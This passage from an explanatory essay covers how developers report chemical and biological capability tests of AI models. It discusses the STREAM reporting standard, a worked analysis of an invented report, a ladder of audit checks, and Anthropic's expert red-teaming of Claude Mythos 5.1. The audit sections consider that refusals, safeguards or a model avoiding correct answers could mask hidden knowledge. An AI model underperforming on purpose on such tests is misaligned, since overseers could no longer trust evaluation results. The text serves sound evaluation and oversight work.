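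*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting on chemical and biological question sets and similar tests. It has 28 criteria and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum requirements. The table lists the disclosures that matter most for a claim of absence.

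| Disclosure | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of questions, and how the developer chose them if it used only some | Calculate an upper limit |
| Answer format and scoring, with any changes to the designers' method | Find the chance level and compare other models |
| Exact model version, and whether it is the released one | Tell whether the result applies to the model people will use |
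| Active safeguards, attempts to get around them, and refusals | Separate refusal from ignorance |
| Prompts, examples, tools, extra training and limits on computation | Judge whether an attacker could get more from the model |
| Scores of human experts, or another baseline | Judge how much ability the score represents |
| Confidence interval and number of runs | Allow for luck |
| The result that would have changed the conclusion, and when the developer chose it | Check that the test could have gone against the developer |

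McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last item with an imaginary developer that registers a threshold before testing. Science undergraduates score 60% on the developer's test, and the test is probably easier than real laboratory work. The developer therefore counts a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, and a higher score as only minor evidence that it has that skill.

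STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers had enough information to see its flaws.

Developers can also mislead readers by leaving results out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal, includes the question of whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. Suppose a developer tests five equally knowledgeable versions on 1,273 questions and publishes only the lowest score. If the versions guess independently, luck alone will make that score about 1.4 percentage points too low on average.

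Some of these details could help an attacker. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests publishing general methods, main findings and limitations, sharing detailed methods within trusted networks, and keeping specific vulnerabilities and private datasets confidential. Outsiders would then lack much of the information they need to judge elicitation. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

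Practice in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, fell well short of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have changed its conclusions. (The three reports may not be typical, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.)

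Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much an omission can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When they added expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question. When SecureBio required models to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

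### An invented report, line by line

Suppose a model report contains these two sentences:

> Our safety-trained model scored 26.1% (zero-shot, letter scoring) on 1,273 biology questions. It has no biological weapons capability.

The developer doesn't say whether "our safety-trained model" is the released version, or whether filters blocked some of the questions. "Safety-trained" could mean that the model learned to refuse, that the developer tried to remove knowledge from it, or both. A model that refused 830 of the questions and correctly answered 332 of the other 443 would also score 26.1%, even though it was right on 75% of the questions it attempted.

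**"Scored 26.1%."** That is 332 right answers. The standard error is 1.23 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is

26.1% + 1.645 × 1.23% ≈ 28.1%

If the know-or-guess model holds, the model knows at most (28.1% − 25%) / 75%, or about 4%, of the answers, which is 53 questions. If tempting wrong options lower its success rate on the questions it doesn't know to 15%, the limit rises to about 15%. Without any assumption about guessing, it could know all 332 answers it got right, and more if it refused questions or avoided correct answers.

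The developer also gives no margin for an equivalence test. The result would have passed with a margin of 5% known answers, but only if the developer had chosen and justified that margin beforehand.

"Zero-shot, letter scoring" describes a single setting, and a capable model can score at chance in one format and far above it in another. The description also leaves unclear how the software scored answers. A refusal could count directly as a wrong answer if the software searched a written reply for a letter, but not if it compared the probabilities of the four letters.

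The number in "on 1,273 biology questions" matches WMDP-Bio, so an outsider can look up the test. Its designers removed the most sensitive material, so a model that knew none of the answers might still know something more dangerous. The answer options also contain cues, which helped three open models score between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions.

The most useful comparison is with the models in *Deep Ignorance* that were trained without most of the relevant documents and still scored about 40%. The invented model scored about 14 points lower, which is too large a gap to be bad luck. It may be too weak to use the cues. If it isn't, something besides ignorance is probably lowering its score.

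The statement "It has no biological weapons capability" is a claim about what the model can do, but the developer based it on a multiple-choice score and tested no tasks, tools or documents. The claim doesn't specify a weapon or a user. It also rules out even partial help, although someone who can do most of the work may need only a little.

### The missing checks, from cheapest to most expensive

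An auditor should ask for the cheapest checks first, because an early result may make the later ones unnecessary.

| Check | Result that supports the claim | Result that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals, unreadable replies and letters in the saved answers | Few refusals, letters evenly spread | Many refusals or one dominant letter: the score doesn't measure knowledge |
| Show the options without the questions | About 25%: 1/m is a reasonable baseline for this model | About 40%: the model uses cues until it sees the question, so suspect refusal, suppression or avoidance |
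| Ask easy biology questions, and hard ones with the answer in a passage | High scores on both | Near chance: something other than ignorance is lowering the score |
| Test a version without filters or learned refusals | Still near chance | Much higher: the safeguards were hiding knowledge |
| Try other formats, worked examples and written reasoning | Near chance in all of them | Well above chance in one: the model may know more, unless cues explain the rise |
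| Train briefly on unrelated text | No change | A large rise: the knowledge was probably still in the weights |
| Train on biology papers, alongside a control model | It learns no faster than the control | It learns faster: it probably kept some of the knowledge |
| Set realistic tasks, with tools and documents | It fails even the separate steps | It completes some steps: it could help a person who can do the rest |
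| Run a trial with human participants | The whole interval is below a preset margin | The interval extends above the margin: uplift is possible or likely |

The first check needs no new computation, and the next few take little more effort than running the test again. A version without safeguards is easy to obtain if the developer kept a copy from before safety training. The developer should use that version in all the later checks too, because refusals could distort each of them.

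The cost then rises steeply. In *Deep Ignorance*, training a model on biology papers took about 34 processor-hours, while training a model from scratch, which a proper control requires, took about 15,600. The control takes roughly 460 times as much processor time as the test it supports, and more for a larger model. A laboratory trial like Active Site's costs far more than either.

For the invented model, the auditor should investigate refusals first, because ordinary safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. If the version without safeguards scores 70%, the developer has to stop claiming that the model lacks the knowledge and argue instead that safeguards control the risk.

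No single result in the middle column proves the claim, but each makes one alternative explanation for the low score less likely.

### Rewriting the claim

From the evidence it has published, the developer could say this:

> In a zero-shot test with letter scoring, our safety-trained model answered 332 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions correctly (26.1%; one-sided 95% upper limit 28.1%). It could reliably answer at most about 4% of the questions, assuming it guessed at random on the rest. We have not tested that assumption or measured what the model can do without its safeguards.

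The only unconditional claim here is about the score. If the developer then ran the first six checks and every result supported it, it could add a claim about knowledge:

> A version without safeguards also scored near chance in every format we tried, although it could answer similar questions when we supplied the relevant text. Training on unrelated documents did not raise its score. We conclude that the model probably does not know most of the answers to these questions. We have not tested whether it could help someone who gives it documents or tools.

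Even the second version is a much weaker claim than "no biological weapons capability". To make a stronger claim, the developer would need evidence from tasks and people, and would have to specify both in the claim.

### A real claim of absence: Claude Mythos 5.1

Unlike the invented developer, who infers inability from a low score, Anthropic had to argue that a model with high scores lacked a capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company treats as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.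 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2.

Question sets could not have established that the model lacked the dangerous capability. It scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts. On a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences, its average score was above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic describes its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk.

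The conclusion rests mainly on red-teaming by experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The median among biologists was 2, while two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings in ways that only someone who knew the field would notice.

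Some evidence points the other way. In one exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant disease specialist from those of teams with a general microbiologist. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. That resembles the substitution CB-2 describes, although the plant disease specialists weren't necessarily world leaders and no team worked without the model.

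The evidence is also weaker because red-teamers generally tested an earlier copy of the model, without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found were somewhat worse in that copy than in the final model. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence. The released model may be more capable than the one the experts judged, so their findings could make a dangerous capability seem absent when it is present.

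Outside reviewers who assessed the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. One of their concerns was how much depended on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. A panel that small can exclude little. If nine experts all give ratings below 4, the calculation used for clean red-teaming results puts the 95% upper limit on the share of similar experts who would give a 4 at 28%. For the three chemists alone, the limit is 63%. The panel wasn't a random sample, so even these limits are optimistic.

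The reviewers also suspected under-elicitation in the RNA task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a processor and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, which gives some support to the reviewers' concern. The graded reports may explain part of that gain, so Anthropic would need to vary the budget alone to measure its effect.

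This criticism weakens the conclusion less than the shortage of experts does, because Anthropic wasn't relying on a low score in the RNA task. A larger budget might raise the model's average above the best human participant's score, but it wouldn't show whether the model can supply the judgment and new ideas that the experts found lacking.

The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of outside verification. Outside experts had taken part in the tests, and Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to assess other risks, but it disclosed no independent assessment of its conclusion about chemical and biological risk. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted a third party to examine the unpublished evidence, question the company and publish its own conclusions. SecureBio has set a precedent by publishing reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers. Outside verification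 matters especially here because readers can recalculate a confidence limit from a published score but can't check an expert's opinion of a plan that is too dangerous to publish.

### Minimum evidence and reasons to retest

The table lists the five claims an evaluator might make from a low score, the minimum evidence needed to justify each, and the changes that should prompt a new test. Each claim also needs the evidence listed for the claims above it, except a claim about uplift, which a trial can support directly.

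| Claim | Minimum evidence | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored near chance | Number of questions, format, model version, score and upper limit | The model, questions or scoring software change |
| It does not know the answers | Near-chance scores without safeguards in several formats, a measured baseline, a passed open-book test and, for an altered model, a failed attempt to recover the knowledge | Someone finds a better prompting or recovery method, or trains the model further |
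| It lacks this body of knowledge | Results below a preset margin on every important subtopic, including questions by people who had no part in altering the model | The training data changes, or researchers publish important new methods in the field |
| It cannot do the task | Failure on realistic tasks with an attacker's tools, documents and budget | Better tools appear, or computation becomes much cheaper |
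| It gives people no uplift | A trial with the relevant users whose whole interval is below a preset margin, or clearly weaker results than a model that such a trial has covered | The users, the task or the resources available without the model change |

A developer can't always wait for one of these changes. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much better prompting and tools will improve a model's performance over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the weights. If the predicted score is above the margin, the claim holds only for a limited time, even if the model doesn't change. A developer releasing the weights has to check this beforehand, because it can't recall downloaded copies.
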